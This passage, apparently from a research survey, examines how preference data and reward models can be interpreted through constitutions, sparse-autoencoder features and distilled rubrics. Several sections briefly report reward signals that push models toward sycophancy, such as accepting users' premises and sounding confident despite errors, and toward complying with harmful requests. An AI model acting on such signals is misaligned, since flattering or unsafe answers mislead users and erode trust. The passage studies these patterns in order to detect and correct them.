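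Many ICAI+ principles contain an exception. One favors concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". A plain list might contain one principle for detail and another for brevity, and leave the executor to choose between them. The exception specifies when brevity takes priority. This is probably one reason the executors agreed more often on ICAI+ principles.

ICAI+ raised the majority vote's accuracy by 3.9 points and the judge's by 1.0. The majority vote then beat the judge in 7 of the 18 combinations, up from none. In DeepSeek's run on AlpacaEval, it rose from 61.7% to 75.0%, ahead of the judge's 72.7%, though with 128 test pairs several points of the gain could be luck. Filtering alone does not explain the improvement. When Clifford and colleagues compared majority votes of ten surviving principles, the votes were significantly more accurate if the principles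 had been rewritten than if they had survived without rewriting.

Adding principles doesn't always make a majority vote more accurate. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy declined beyond 20 to 30 principles because the later, weaker ones began to outvote the better ones.

### Different models read the same principle differently

All of this takes the annotator's votes as given, but the votes also depend on which model casts them. Clifford and colleagues took ten original principles from each of the six models' lists and had all six models apply all 60 to test pairs. Two models agreed on whether a principle applied 82.8% of the time. When both thought that it did, they agreed on which response it favored 72.2% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0% for these original principles, but its detailed results show that 73.0% is the figure for ICAI+ principles.)

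A model asked twice about the same principle and pair of responses gave the same answer 87.0% of the time on whether the principle applied and 80.5% on which response it favored. These rates are surprisingly low, given that Clifford and colleagues used the setting that should make a model's answers most repeatable. Two models disagree on about 28% of votes and one model disagrees with itself on about 20%, so only around 8 points clearly come from changing the model. This supports a weaker version of the researchers' conclusion that a substantial part of the disagreement between models reflects genuinely different readings.

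Agreement also varied widely between pairs of models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek agreed on 79.9% of votes, almost as often as a model agrees with itself, while pairs that included GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, averaged about 66%. The instructions probably added some noise too, because they told the annotator to be decisive and, when uncertain, to choose the response that fits better overall, which turned many near-ties into votes.

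Rewriting the principles did little to solve this problem. With ICAI+ principles, agreement on votes was 73.0% and agreement on whether a principle applied fell to 80.9%, mostly because of GPT-5.4-nano. Adding an exception to a principle makes it clearer about conflicts, but also gives a small model more conditions to misapply.

Other studies find similar disagreement using texts that people wrote:

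- **Anthropic's constitution.** He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, turned it into 56 rules and asked five open models whether replies complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the replies. This sounds worse than it is: if each of five models departed from a shared verdict only 13% of the time, they would also fail to be unanimous on half of the replies.
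- **OpenAI's Model Spec,** the company's published description of how its models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave the whole document to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Any two of them agreed on about 70% of verdicts, largely because they interpreted the principles differently. The test questions deliberately set two values against each other, so ordinary questions would probably produce less disagreement.
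- **Rubrics for research reports.** *Autorubric* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 3 Flash, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two models scored 0.65 on reports from the weakest system tested and 0.40 on reports from the strongest.

He and colleagues also tried to remove the ambiguity by rewording rules. They took five rules on which one model's verdicts varied widely across 12 approaches to interpretation borrowed from law. They measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 when all 12 verdicts match and 1 when they split evenly. Rewording brought the entropy close to 0 for most of the five rules.

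One rule originally required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. After it was revised to require only that a reply not "promote or condone" them, its entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A reply on an unrelated subject, such as a soup recipe, satisfies the new rule but arguably breaks the old one. Most of the seven people who checked the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, and the new rule may well be what the drafters wanted. Still, the models seem to agree more on this rule partly because it now requires less.

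### Why a small decision tree cannot count votes

The single decision tree was the least accurate executor in Clifford and colleagues' table. They give a mathematical reason, which is that a decision tree needs an enormous number of leaves to compute a majority vote. The same reason applies to TREPAN's difficulty with promoters.

Suppose that there are *d* principles, that *d* is odd, and that every principle votes for A or B. The claim is that any tree that always gives the majority's answer has at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves. The proof counts how many sets of votes each leaf can handle:

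1. A leaf that answers A must have checked at least (d+1)/2 votes for A. If it had checked fewer, all the unchecked votes could be for B, and the answer would be wrong.
2. That leaves at most (d−1)/2 votes unchecked, so a single leaf can handle at most 2^((d−1)/2) different sets of votes.
3. There are 2^d possible sets of votes, and A has the majority in half of them, 2^(d−1).
4. Dividing 2^(d−1) by 2^((d−1)/2) gives at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves that answer A.

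With 31 principles, this comes to 2^15, or 32,768, leaves. The same count applies to leaves that answer B, so the minimum is at least 65,536. A priority order over 31 principles needs only 63 leaves, two per principle and one for the case in which none applies. The tree checks the most reliable principle first, answers if that principle votes, and otherwise moves on to the next.

A tree small enough to read therefore tends toward a priority order, even when a majority vote would predict better. The results fit this explanation. With ICAI+ principles, the learned trees agreed with the priority vote on 95.5% of pairs but with the majority vote on only 83.7%. LightGBM, which can approximate counting by adding up many trees, did about as well as the majority vote.

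The lemma is about trees that test one yes-or-no condition at a time. A majority vote can still be easy to read, because a single m-of-n test, "at least 16 of these 31 principles favor A", expresses the whole rule.

### How much of the accuracy belongs to the judge

Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the accuracy credited to a constitution comes from the judge's own unwritten policy. An LLM judge can decide which principles matter, add criteria missing from the list, and settle conflicts by its own preferences. These choices may improve its predictions, but someone reading the constitution cannot see them.

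The gap in accuracy between the judge and the majority vote is a rough measure of this contribution. It was largest for GPT-5.4-nano on PRISM, where the judge reached 69.3% and a majority vote on the same principles reached 59.0%. A better measure would be the accuracy of the same judge with no constitution, which Clifford and colleagues do not report.

Buyl and colleagues found evidence that when principles conflict, an off-the-shelf judge often settles the conflict differently from the annotators whose choices it is supposed to explain. From the response pairs on which principles conflicted, they estimated how strongly each annotator or model favored each principle, using a formula like the Bradley-Terry model with principles in place of responses. On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, GPT-4o ranked 35% of all pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human annotators, and DeepSeek-V3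 did so for 53%, about what a random order would give. The figures were only 14% and 21% for two reward models fine-tuned on the human labels. All these figures are approximate because they rely on GPT-4o's judgment of which response each principle favors.

However, better principles cut the accuracy gap between the judge and the majority vote from 3.8 points to 0.9. If the judge's advantage came only from a better way of combining principles, improving the list should not have helped the majority vote so much more than the judge. Clifford and colleagues take this to mean that part of the original gap came from weak principles. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the text of the principles matters, since choosing rubrics by how well they fit human preferences raised judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%.

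How scores are combined may matter less once the criteria are good. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the criteria and the verdicts on them fixed and compared four ways of weighting and adding the scores. Accuracy stayed between 72.2% and 73.2% with one judge, and between 71.3% and 73.3% with another. However, all four schemes were variations on a weighted sum, so the comparison did not test a priority order. Methods with similar accuracy can also make different decisions. On ICAI+ principles, the majority vote and the LLM judge were less than a point apart in accuracy but disagreed on more than a fifth of the pairs.

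Greater agreement among judges does not necessarily bring their decisions closer to what people want. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this with five AI judges from three companies, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. An editor model rewrote only the rubric clauses on which the judges disagreed most, without using any human labels. On ratings of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rewriting the same number of other clauses produced almost none of that gain. Agreement with human experts did not change detectably. On medical conversations and chat replies, neither kind of agreement improved by the study's preset standard.

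ICAI+ uses human labels when it rewrites principles, which may be why the majority vote became more accurate as well as closer to the judge. This makes the vote the better way for an auditor to apply the principles, since anyone can check which principles decided a given pair and the vote is only about one point less accurate than the judge. The votes still come from a language model, and when two models both apply an ICAI+ principle to a pair, they disagree 27% of the time about which response it favors.

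## Features found in preference data by sparse autoencoders

WIMHF (short for *What's In My Human Feedback?*), a method by Movva and colleagues, first uses a sparse autoencoder to find the ways in which paired responses regularly differ. A language model then describes those differences, and WIMHF uses the preference labels only in the last step. Inverse Constitutional AI and ICAI+, by contrast, both start by having a language model guess why an annotator preferred a response.

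### How a sparse autoencoder works

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Movva and colleagues used an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers for each response. Subtracting response B's numbers from response A's gives a vector *d* that encodes how the two differ, but a reader can't interpret any single number in it.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites such a vector as a sum of a few recurring parts:

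d ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z₃₂v₃₂.

Each *v* is a direction, a list of 1,536 numbers that stays the same for every pair. Each *z* is the activity of one feature, or how much of that feature's direction the pair contains. The encoder layer computes the activities from *d* and sets all but the strongest to zero. The decoder layer holds the directions, multiplies each by its activity, and adds up the results. Training adjusts both layers to make the sum as close to *d* as possible.

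In WIMHF, only about four of the 32 features are active for an average pair of responses. Because so few are active, the network does best when each feature represents a difference found in many pairs, such as one response using a list and the other not. Researchers hope that people will recognize these differences, but the training does not require this.

Suppose A gives numbered steps and B refuses to answer. The autoencoder might rewrite *d* as 0.8 times a "list" direction minus 0.6 times a "refusal" direction. The minus sign means that B refuses. Most sparse autoencoders don't allow negative activity. Movva and colleagues allowed it because the network otherwise used two features for each concept, one for its presence in A and one for its presence in B.

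Interpretability researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on language models' internal activations, which takes tens of thousands of features. Preference data needs far fewer because two replies to the same prompt differ in fewer ways. Increasing the number of features from 32 to 128 did not improve predictions of the preference labels, but on Community Alignment it increased the number of distinct, interpretable features from 24 to 72. An auditor looking for rare patterns might want to use 128 features.

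### From features to preferences

WIMHF has three steps:

1. **Find the differences.** The researchers train a separate autoencoder on each dataset. They leave out questions with a correct answer, such as math and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right.
2. **Describe them.** GPT-5 reads five pairs on which a feature is very active and describes what separates the responses. It does this five times with different pairs. GPT-5 mini then takes each description and votes, on 300 new pairs, for the response that fits it better, or for neither. The program keeps the description whose votes best track the feature's activity, and drops the feature if the correlation could be due to chance.
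3. **Relate them to the labels.** For each feature, a logistic regression estimates

P(A is preferred) = sigmoid(α + β × z + γ × difference in word count).

The weight β measures how the feature relates to the choice, and γ accounts for the effect of length. Without the length term, several of the features that predict the labels just indicate that a response is longer.

Movva and colleagues call the correlation in step 2 "fidelity", meaning fidelity to the feature and not to a reward model. The threshold is fairly low. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 passes, and the average was 0.33. Votes with only three possible values can't match a continuous activity perfectly, but 0.33 still leaves most of the variation unexplained. The researchers call the descriptions a starting point and advise reading pairs across a range of activity before trusting any description.

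### Measurable and expressed preferences

The first two steps don't use the labels. They give a dataset's *measurable preferences*, the ways its paired responses differ regardless of which one won. The regression then gives the *expressed preferences*, the differences that predict the winner.

You can't learn a preference from a dataset if the two responses in each pair never differ on it. Suppose that in every pair, both responses take a secular view or both take a traditional one. The activity *z* of a secular-or-traditional feature is then zero for every pair, so β × z is also zero and every value of β fits the labels equally well, no matter how many annotators label the pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs would still give secular and traditional answers different scores, but the difference would have to come from its pretraining or from other patterns in the data.

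The features found in preference data depend heavily on how the responses were generated. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses independently from 21 language models, and its features mostly concern style, tone and whether the model engages with a topic like abortion at all. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with deliberately diverse values, and its features concern content, such as whether a response recommends luxury or mentions social justice. Developers can check which features vary across responses before they pay for labels.

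### How much of the labels the features recover

Movva and colleagues tested the features by predicting labels from the activities of all 32 at once. They compared the result with a regression on the raw embeddings and with a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. The figures are AUC, and the last column is the features' gain over chance (0.5) as a percentage of the reward model's gain.

| Dataset | 32 features | Raw embeddings | Reward model | Share of reward model's gain (%) |
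|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67 |

The 67% is the average of the five percentages. Dividing the average gains (0.172 by 0.266) gives 65%. This difference is small compared with the range from 30% to 93%, which shows that a list of features can capture nearly all of the pattern in one dataset and miss most of it in another.

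More of the loss comes from the embeddings than from the autoencoder. With the same averaging, the features keep 84% of the embeddings' gain, while the embeddings keep 77% of the reward model's. On HH-RLHF, the embeddings alone lose about half of the reward model's gain. One reason is that WIMHF embeds only the responses, without the prompt. Adding terms for how prompt and response interact raised the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674.

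The 60.4% match with annotators' own notes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge was instructed to ignore the direction of a preference. If the feature was "does not discuss AI" and the annotator wrote that they liked the discussion of AI, the judge was supposed to count a match. The test therefore shows that the features identify topics the annotators cared about, but not that they get the direction of the preferences right.

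Three machine learning researchers from outside the project also rated the sentences describing 47 features that predicted the labels. By majority vote, they found all 47 clear and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. They did not judge whether each sentence fit its feature. Of WIMHF's top 50 features, 43 were significant predictors, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI, an older method.

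### What seven datasets reward

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to the five datasets above, to PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains comparisons about safety, and to the mixture of preference data used for Tulu 3, an open language model. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in a response's chance of being preferred when it has more of the feature than the other response, with length held constant.

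| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering directly | −14 | 23 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request | −34 | 27 |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 | 23 |
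| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10 |
| Tulu 3 | Uses coherent, fluent language | +43 | 10 |

The −31 is the difference in win rate between a response that refuses and one whose rival refuses. If the effect is symmetric, the refusing response wins about 34 or 35 times in 100.

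On Chatbot Arena, the pairs where the refusal feature is strongest mostly involve toxic requests that one model rightly turned down. Voters almost always picked the response that complied, while HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF annotators did the opposite. Developers often mix such datasets to train one reward model. The usual training can't represent the disagreement, so the model gets contradictory signals about the same behavior.

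The autoencoders differ between datasets, so their features can't be compared directly. Instead, GPT-5 mini applied the same 12 feature descriptions to 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely on HH-RLHF. An informal tone was strongly preferred on Chatbot Arena, but on PRISM it had the largest negative effect of the 12 features.

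The sustainability result shows how an accurate description of the labels can mislead. Community Alignment's annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. For example, when someone asked for outfits for a formal event, the losing response told them to rent or buy secondhand. A dislike of environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because about 75% of the annotators describe themselves as center or left-leaning. WIMHF's features miss the irrelevance because they describe only the responses, and relevance depends on the prompt. A reward model could likewise learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

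Annotators in the Community Alignment dataset disagreed most about whether responses should use paragraphs or lists. The average annotator strongly preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues adjusted only the weight on this feature for each of the most active annotators, using up to 16 of that annotator's conversations. This raised AUC on those annotators' other conversations by up to 1.1%. A black-box method might raise AUC more, but it could also tailor responses to a user's politics.

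### Flipping the labels on refusals

The researchers relabeled the harmful votes by swapping the winner and loser in the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs with the strongest refusal feature, then trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing gets 25%, rose 37 percentage points, from 8.9% to 46.2%.

The original 8.9% means that the model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The later 46.2% is still poor, since eight open reward models that Zhang and colleagues list for the same test score between 82% and 98% on safety. Flipping labels removed a harmful signal from the data, but a developer would still need to add safety data.

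The same swap raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Elo rating on the public leaderboard by 112 points, enough to pass Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Refusing toxic requests can evidently lower a chatbot's ranking substantially.

### Autoencoders inside reward models

WIMHF describes the preference labels, while other researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to the reward model's internal activations to describe what it learned from those labels. In an early attempt, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) fitted an autoencoder with about 32,000 features to each of six layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. To find the features that mattered, they used a fast approximation to estimate how removing each one would change the reward, then removed the top 300 one at a time to measure the actual effect.

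One feature was active on "I don't know", and removing it raised the reward of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the reward for web addresses and repeated text. Some raised the reward for no good reason. For example, adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its score, and so did having the assistant admit that it was wrong and the user right. Removing the features behind these effects usually removed only part of the reward difference, and Riggs and Brinkmann say they did not explain all of the reward differences. They looked only at the 2,000 pairs with the largest differences, out of about 155,000.

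The "I don't know" feature is consistent with WIMHF's finding that HH-RLHF annotators disliked uncertainty. WIMHF analyzed the labels, while the feature came from a model trained on them, so the match is reasonable evidence that the model learned the pattern from the data.

Zhang and colleagues went further and built a reward model, SARM, whose score is a weighted sum of autoencoder features. It takes two stages:

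1. **Train the autoencoder.** The researchers ran 50 million passages of ordinary web text through a Llama 3 model and trained an autoencoder on its middle layer. They used only the activations at the end of each sentence, to get features about a whole sentence's meaning.
2. **Train the reward model.** They threw away the layers above the middle, froze the encoder, and gave each feature a weight. Training on 80,000 preference pairs then adjusted the weights and the lower layers.

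The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, ahead of GPT-4.1 (72.3) and the ordinary reward model Skywork-Llama-8B (71.8), despite having only about 4.3 billion parameters. Its learned weights look sensible. A feature that GPT-4o described as calculations and programming has a positive weight, and one for harmful advice has a negative weight. When the researchers multiplied the weight of the feature most closely tied to safety, the scores of good answers to safety prompts rose and the others barely moved. Changing a weight can't affect a response on which the feature is inactive, so part of this result is guaranteed, but it does show that the feature is active mostly on the right responses.

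A SARM score is harder to read than a WIMHF regression. Based on its settings, the largest version has 65,536 features with 192 active on each response, so every score is a sum of 192 terms. The feature names are also unreliable. GPT-4o described one feature as ethical considerations, "with no clear deviations", but one of the three passages printed for it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." One sentence about reusable code appears as an example of both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". The lower layers keep training after the encoder is frozen, so a feature's meaning may also change after the autoencoder learns it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match human concepts.

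Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, trained a reward model with about 1,000 labeled pairs and less than 1% of the trainable parameters of the usual approach, and reached similar accuracy. They passed each response through a frozen language model and used a published autoencoder to find the 128 features most typical of preferred responses and the 128 most typical of rejected ones. For each response, they measured how far the language model's activations point along the directions of those 256 features, and a small network turned the measurements into a score. The score is hard to interpret because the small network has roughly 130,000 weights and mixes the directions together.

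### The case against sparse autoencoders

By 2025 researchers were asking whether sparse autoencoders were worth using. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examines this question for probing, which means training a simple classifier on a model's activations to detect a property the researcher has already chosen. It cites a paper whose title includes the claim that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Researchers worry that raw activations may work just as well when the property is known in advance.

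That objection applies to SparseRM, as its own experiments show. Liu and colleagues gave the scoring network four kinds of input and measured its accuracy on preference pairs about safety, adversarial prompts and truthfulness:

| Input to the scoring network | SafeRLHF (%) | Red-Teaming (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
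| The features' own activity | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| All activations, no autoencoder | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions were almost as accurate as carefully selected ones, and accuracy was slightly higher without the autoencoder. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the selected directions mean anything. Liu and colleagues reply that their version worked better for training a chatbot, because the chatbot's responses differ from the labeled pairs and the selected directions are less affected by that difference. The chatbots trained with it scored higher on all three tests, but only by 0.3 to 1.2 points, which could easily be chance.

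The evidence for SARM is mixed. Replacing the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size lowered its score from 73.6 to 68.4, so the learned features help. A comparison with an ordinary reward model built from the same half of Llama and trained on the same pairs would be more informative, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one. They compare SARM with models from a public leaderboard instead.

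This criticism applies much less to WIMHF, because nobody needs it to predict labels. Movva and colleagues found that raw embeddings and reward models both do that better. WIMHF's purpose is to find patterns that nobody listed in advance. Movva also co-authored a 2025 paper that makes this distinction, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. For discovery, the right baseline is another way of finding readable features. On average, 19.6 of the autoencoder's 32 features got a description that passed the test in step 2, compared with 12.7 when the researchers used the 32 embedding numbers that varied most and 4.9 when they used principal components, a standard way of summarizing vectors. The autoencoder did clearly better, although 12.7 is high given that individual embedding numbers are supposed to mean nothing on their own.

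It is harder to tell whether any of this works better than reading examples. One reader pointed out to Riggs and Brinkmann that people at AI companies already look at high-scoring responses, notice something like length, and test it. Another found that in HH-RLHF, "https://" appeared only in the losing response in 940 pairs and only in the winning one in 199, so simple counting explains the penalty on web addresses. But that reader knew to count web addresses because the autoencoder had already turned them up, which is a fair reason to use one for discovery.

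It is also unclear how stable the features are. Movva and colleagues reran WIMHF on HH-RLHF, once with a different random seed and once with a different embedding model, and found the features very similar. Their evidence is five matched pairs of descriptions for each rerun, and some of the matches are loose. For example, "does not provide concrete instructions" for a harmful or rude action is paired with "responds briefly without providing specific, detailed information". The matching procedure always returns the nearest description, however distant, so a few examples can't show how many features would reappear in a rerun.

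An auditor can avoid much of this problem by testing a feature's description instead of the feature itself. A language model applies the description to new pairs, and the auditor checks whether its judgments predict the labels, as Movva and colleagues did with their 12 shared descriptions. The claim then no longer depends on the autoencoder. It does depend on how the language model interprets the description, so the disagreements between annotator models that Clifford and colleagues measured become a problem again.

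## Rubrics distilled from reward models and used as rewards

Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, trained a language model to write rubrics that lead an LLM judge to the same choices as a reward model. Their method, ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), produces text directly, whereas a sparse autoencoder splits a reward model into thousands of features that somebody then has to put into words. Like TREPAN, ARGO treats the model it explains only as a source of labels and doesn't use its weights.

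### Matching the reward model's probabilities

The two scores that a reward model gives to a pair of responses imply a probability that one beats the other. An LLM judge with a rubric can also give a probability. ARGO looks for the rubric that makes the two probabilities as similar as possible, and measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the reward model gives response A a probability of *p* and the judge gives it *q*, the KL divergence for that pair is

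p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

Suppose the reward model gives A a probability of 80%. The penalty then depends on the judge as follows:

| Judge's probability for A (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.09 |
| 80 | 0 |
| 95 | 0.14 |
| 99 | 0.43 |

ARGO's KL divergence penalty depends on how strongly the reward model prefers A, as well as on which answer it prefers. A judge that is 99% sure of A picks the same winner as the reward model, but its penalty is nearly as large as that of a judge that leans toward B. If ARGO only counted matching winners, judges that were 60%, 80% and 99% sure of A would all earn the same credit.

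Ordinary training adjusts weights in tiny steps, which is impossible with the words of a rubric. ARGO instead uses reinforcement learning to train a language model that writes rubrics. Each round has four steps:

1. **Write.** The model proposes a batch of rubrics, most of them with a list of criteria, a description of each, and a scoring scheme.
2. **Score.** The LLM judge applies each rubric to the training pairs. The rubric's score is how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
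3. **Update.** Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. **Give feedback.** The program reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the model's instructions to reflect what worked and what didn't.

The judge's weights stay fixed, so any improvement has to come from the text of the rubrics. But each rubric gets a single score, so a useless criterion can remain if the rest of the rubric is good. A high score is therefore weak evidence that any single sentence in it helps.

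### What general users and experts rewarded

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on the choices of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better.

A top-scoring rubric for general users ranks relevance first. "Concrete Deliverables & Examples", such as code, lists, names and steps, ranks second, with the note "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies." Accuracy ranks fourth. According to other notes, the reward model favors accepting the user's premise and using a confident tone, and may penalize a refusal to guess. The researchers warn that a chatbot trained on these preferences could confidently produce whatever the user asked for, with mistakes that only a careful reader would notice. They also connect the pattern to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in GPT-4o.

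The expert rubric starts with giving the exact answer requested and few extras, followed by accuracy. It penalizes invented details and false claims of completed actions, such as "email sent". It also favors refusals under 60 words. Some of the expert criteria conflict. One requires the reply to match the user's language, but a note on biases describes a mismatch as tolerable if the writing is fluent and natural.

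The researchers acknowledge that the two groups saw different prompts and responses, so the rubrics reflect more than a difference in taste. The general users may have seen more replies in which a useful list contained a small mistake.

Sodhi and colleagues also tried ARGO on a reward model for web pages, trained on people's judgments of how pages looked. The extracted rubric gives the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page works. In one example, the reward model preferred the page with the better layout even though its buttons were broken. This is expected, since the raters were judging looks, but it matters to a developer who uses the model as a general measure of page quality. They suggest adding a separate signal for whether pages function.

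### What the 76% and the 64% measure

For the general users, Sodhi and colleagues also fitted rubrics directly to people's choices. These reached about 64% on unseen pairs, while the rubrics fitted to the reward model reached about 76%. The researchers think the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices, as Agrawal and colleagues' network did with the Moral Machine votes.

The post defines accuracy as agreement with the reward model on unseen pairs, so the 76% measures fidelity. It does not repeat the definition for the 64%, so that figure has two plausible readings.

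The researchers may have scored both sets of rubrics against the reward model. That would favor the rubrics that ARGO had trained to imitate it, and the gap would be weak evidence of which rubrics better describe what people want.

They may instead have scored each set against the kind of label it was learned from. The 64% would then be accuracy on people's choices, and label noise alone could explain the gap. If a rubric matches the reward model on 76% of pairs, and people's choices differ from the reward model's on a random 23% of pairs, the rubric would match people's choices on 0.76 × 0.77 + 0.24 × 0.23 = 64% of pairs. A disagreement rate of 23% is ordinary. The 52-billion-parameter reward model mentioned earlier disagreed with about 28% of the labels in part of HH-RLHF. The calculation is rough because real disagreements are not random, but it shows that the two figures could describe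 equally good rubrics.

The post does not report how well both sets of rubrics predict the same unseen human choices, which is the test needed to tell whether the reward model helped. It also does not report how often the judge agreed with the reward model without a rubric, so some of the 76% may come from the judge's existing preferences.

### Better scores with fewer explicit rules

The expert rubrics changed form over about 1,000 rounds of training. In the first 200 rounds, many had "gates" that limited a response's score, such as a maximum of 3 overall for a response with an invented reference. Rubrics from the next 400 rounds tended to use percentage weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task, 20% for accuracy and 5% for tone. After that, most of the gates and weights disappeared, and the judge had to combine the criteria without set rules. Fidelity rose sharply twice, roughly when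 the form changed.

Sodhi and colleagues say that gates and caps are easy to misapply. Suppose response A deserves 8 and response B deserves 6, but the judge mistakes a real reference in A for an invented one. A gate cuts A to 3, and B wins. If accuracy is one criterion among several, the same mistake might lower A's score by only one point, and A still wins. This explanation is plausible, but Sodhi and colleagues changed the wording of the criteria along with the scoring scheme and did not test the two separately.

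The simpler rubrics are easier to read but specify less. In the weighted version, accuracy counts four times as much as tone. Readers of the later version can tell that both matter, but would have to test the judge to find out how much.

ARGO learns one rubric for a whole domain, which the researchers say may be too coarse when sales reports and legal documents call for different things. They suggest combining shared criteria with some that depend on the prompt. They also don't know whether editing a rubric would change a chatbot trained on it. For example, nobody has tested whether deleting the tolerance for minor inaccuracies would lead the chatbot to make fewer mistakes. Gaebler and colleagues' penalty for sycophancy did change their trained model, but they had built the reward from named items instead of extracting it.

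### A shared bank of criteria

Other researchers in 2026 made the criteria depend on the prompt and proposed using them in place of a reward model. One reason was that judges do much worse on *RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark of hard pairs, with rubrics they write themselves than with the human-written ones it includes. *Support Vector Rubrics* reports that the open model GPT-OSS-120B got 59.0% of the pairs right with its own rubrics and 83.1% with the human ones.

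The paper's explanation is that language models write criteria that describe a good answer, such as clarity and completeness. When two answers are close, both usually meet these criteria. Human rubrics are more likely to name the thing that separates them, such as a missing safety warning. Support Vector Rubrics therefore builds its criteria from differences between paired responses. (The paper calls each criterion a rubric.) The method has four steps:

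1. **Collect criteria.** A language model reads a labeled pair and writes two to six criteria that the winner meets better than the loser. The program merges near-duplicates from all the pairs into one bank.
2. **Apply them.** For each criterion, an LLM judge decides whether each response passes and which one does better. A pass against a fail counts as 1 point, and doing better counts as 0.25, so the result *z* runs from −1.25 to +1.25.
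3. **Fit the weights.** Each criterion gets a weight *w*, which is the same for every prompt. A small network, the selector, reads only the prompt and gives each criterion a relevance *α*, which is zero for most of them.
4. **Look for hard cases.** The program finds pairs that the current model gets wrong or only just gets right. A language model writes a plausible but worse alternative to each winning answer, and then proposes criteria that would tell the two apart. The program removes criteria that contribute little and starts another round. The researchers ran three rounds.

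The margin between responses A and B is Σ αᵢ × wᵢ × zᵢ, and A wins if it is positive. Suppose a user wants a short, polite reply to an email. Response A is one paragraph, and response B adds several topics that the user didn't mention. With invented numbers, the calculation might be:

| Criterion | α | w | z | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to what the user asked for | 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
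| Has a polite tone | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| Covers all the relevant information | 0.2 | 1.5 | −1.25 | −0.38 |

The margin is about 0.8, so A wins. Training uses the same loss as an ordinary reward model, except that the margin replaces the difference between two scores.

Training on 36,591 pairs produced a bank of 1,024 criteria, and the judge uses six of them per prompt. On RubricBench the judge scored 82.8% with these criteria, compared with 83.1% for the human rubrics and 61.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters. But on three general benchmarks it averaged 87.2%, against 90.3% for Skywork and 87.0% for the same judge with no rubric. It did worst on safety, scoring 72.4% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where Skywork scored 96.7%. Only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concern safety, because the training data had few examples of refusals.

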